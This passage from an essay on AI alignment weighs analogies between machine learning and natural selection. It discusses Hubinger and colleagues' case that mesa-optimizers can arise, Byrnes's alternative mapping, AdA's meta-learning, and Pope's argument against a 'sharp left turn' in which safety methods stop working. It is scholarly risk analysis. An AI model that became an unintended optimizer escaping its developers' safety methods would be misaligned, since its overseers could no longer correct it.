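The differences so far concern details of the comparison. Some critics reject the comparison itself.

Hubinger and colleagues defend a limited use of the comparison with natural selection. Natural selection favours organisms only by their results, yet it produced human brains that search for ways to reach goals. They treat this as "to some extent, an existence proof" that a base optimizer can produce a mesa-optimizer. They also use the comparison to illustrate their toy model, and give human survival in the savanna as their example of a task that seems to have rewarded mesa-optimizers.

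The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this picture in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes expects people to design its learning algorithm themselves, as they have designed most learning algorithms, and proposes a different mapping:

| In animals | If training corresponds to evolution | Byrnes's mapping |
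|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| Genome | Trained weights | The code for the agent and its training |
| Learning during life | Changes in memory during an episode | Gradient descent |
| Adult behaviour | What the agent does once it has learned the task | What the trained agent does |

His main reason is that automated design suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he thinks people are better placed to write them.

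If this mapping is right, 100,000 CoinRun levels resemble the experiences of one very long life. Theories about variation between lifetimes would then not directly apply to them, and a closer comparison would be an animal that travelled widely while young. Zador takes a position between the two mappings. He argues that ordinary training plays the role of both evolution and learning, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as supervised learning.

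AdA fits the first mapping better than most agents do. It loses its memory at the end of each episode, just as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, and gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produced its learning procedure. Byrnes argues that, in such cases, meta-learning mostly adjusts settings inside an algorithm that people designed, though he allows for exceptions. People designed AdA's network and training method, but they did not program how it explores. The comparison is therefore useful for AdA, but this does not affect his forecast about AGI.

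Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against a different use of evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems' abilities leap ahead, as humanity's did, and methods for keeping them safe stop working. Pope attributes humanity's sudden rise to culture. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and before culture, nearly everything a person learned was lost at death. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't train a system for billions of steps and then delete it, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

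Pope also cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation to adapt to each task than it used for the outer process. Later researchers removed almost all of the adaptation and got about the same performance. A network trained on many tasks may therefore end up with general features that need little further learning, even when its designers meant it to learn each new task.

He concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution and see that the cause is absent from AI development, evolution is no evidence about AI at all. This is too strong when applied to Hubinger and colleagues' limited claim. Culture may explain why human abilities grew so fast, but selection by results still produced brains that plan. This shows that such an outcome is possible, but it is little evidence of how often gradient descent will reach it.

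A good test of the claims about variety is still whether the cause proposed for natural selection also operates in training. Stephens's condition carries over because it depends on when experience is useful, and Lange and Sprekeler's networks showed the same pattern without any genes. Potts's mechanism carries over less well. Its main difficulty in nature is that specialists can eliminate generalists during a long stable phase, and training that mixes levels from one episode to the next has no such phase. Generated levels can therefore favour versatility even if slow climate swings never did.

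Planning helped Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey because they had partial cover, a predator whose next move mattered, and mistakes that could not be undone. These conditions also carry over, because they belong to the problem and not to how the prey came to solve it. A small family of generated levels can include all three, while a generator that produces billions of levels may still omit them.
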